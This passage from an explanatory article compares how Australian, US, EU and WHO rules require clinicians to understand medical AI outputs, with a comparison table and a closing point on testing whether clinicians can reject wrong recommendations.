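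In 2019 the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists published ethical principles under which a doctor must be able to interpret the basis of an AI's result. This is a demanding standard, but it is professional guidance, not a legal ban on AI that doctors can't interpret. Australia also has an exemption for software that supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it. Like the similar American exemption, it excludes software that analyses medical images.

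The World Health Organization took a middle position in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. It says AI should be explainable as far as possible and to the extent that the person receiving the explanation can follow it. It acknowledges that full explainability may reduce accuracy, and calls for rigorous testing in the settings where people will use the system. The guidance doesn't bind governments or specify how much accuracy to give up for explainability.

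### What each rule asks people to understand

The rules ask for different combinations of the four things a clinician might understand about a model.

| Rule | How it computes | What drove the result | Why that is a sign of disease | How reliable it is for such patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | In outline | Yes | Partly, because the inputs need an accepted medical meaning | Yes |
| US device authorisation | No | No | No | The FDA reviews the evidence |
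| AI Act, Article 13 | No | Where applicable | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | As far as correct interpretation requires it | No | Yes, as abilities and limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The main elements of the decision | No | No |
| C-203/22 | The principles, not the formula | Yes | No | No |
| Australian device law | No | No | No | The regulator requires evidence |
| WHO guidance | As far as possible | As far as possible | No | Yes, through testing |

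The last two European rows concern explanations given to the person affected, who may be a patient, while the American exemption and Articles 13 and 14 concern the professional using the software.

Providing information doesn't guarantee that clinicians understand it. The FDA comes closest to addressing this when it notes that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use their software as the fourth criterion intends. In such a test, a developer could include recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many right and wrong ones clinicians reject.
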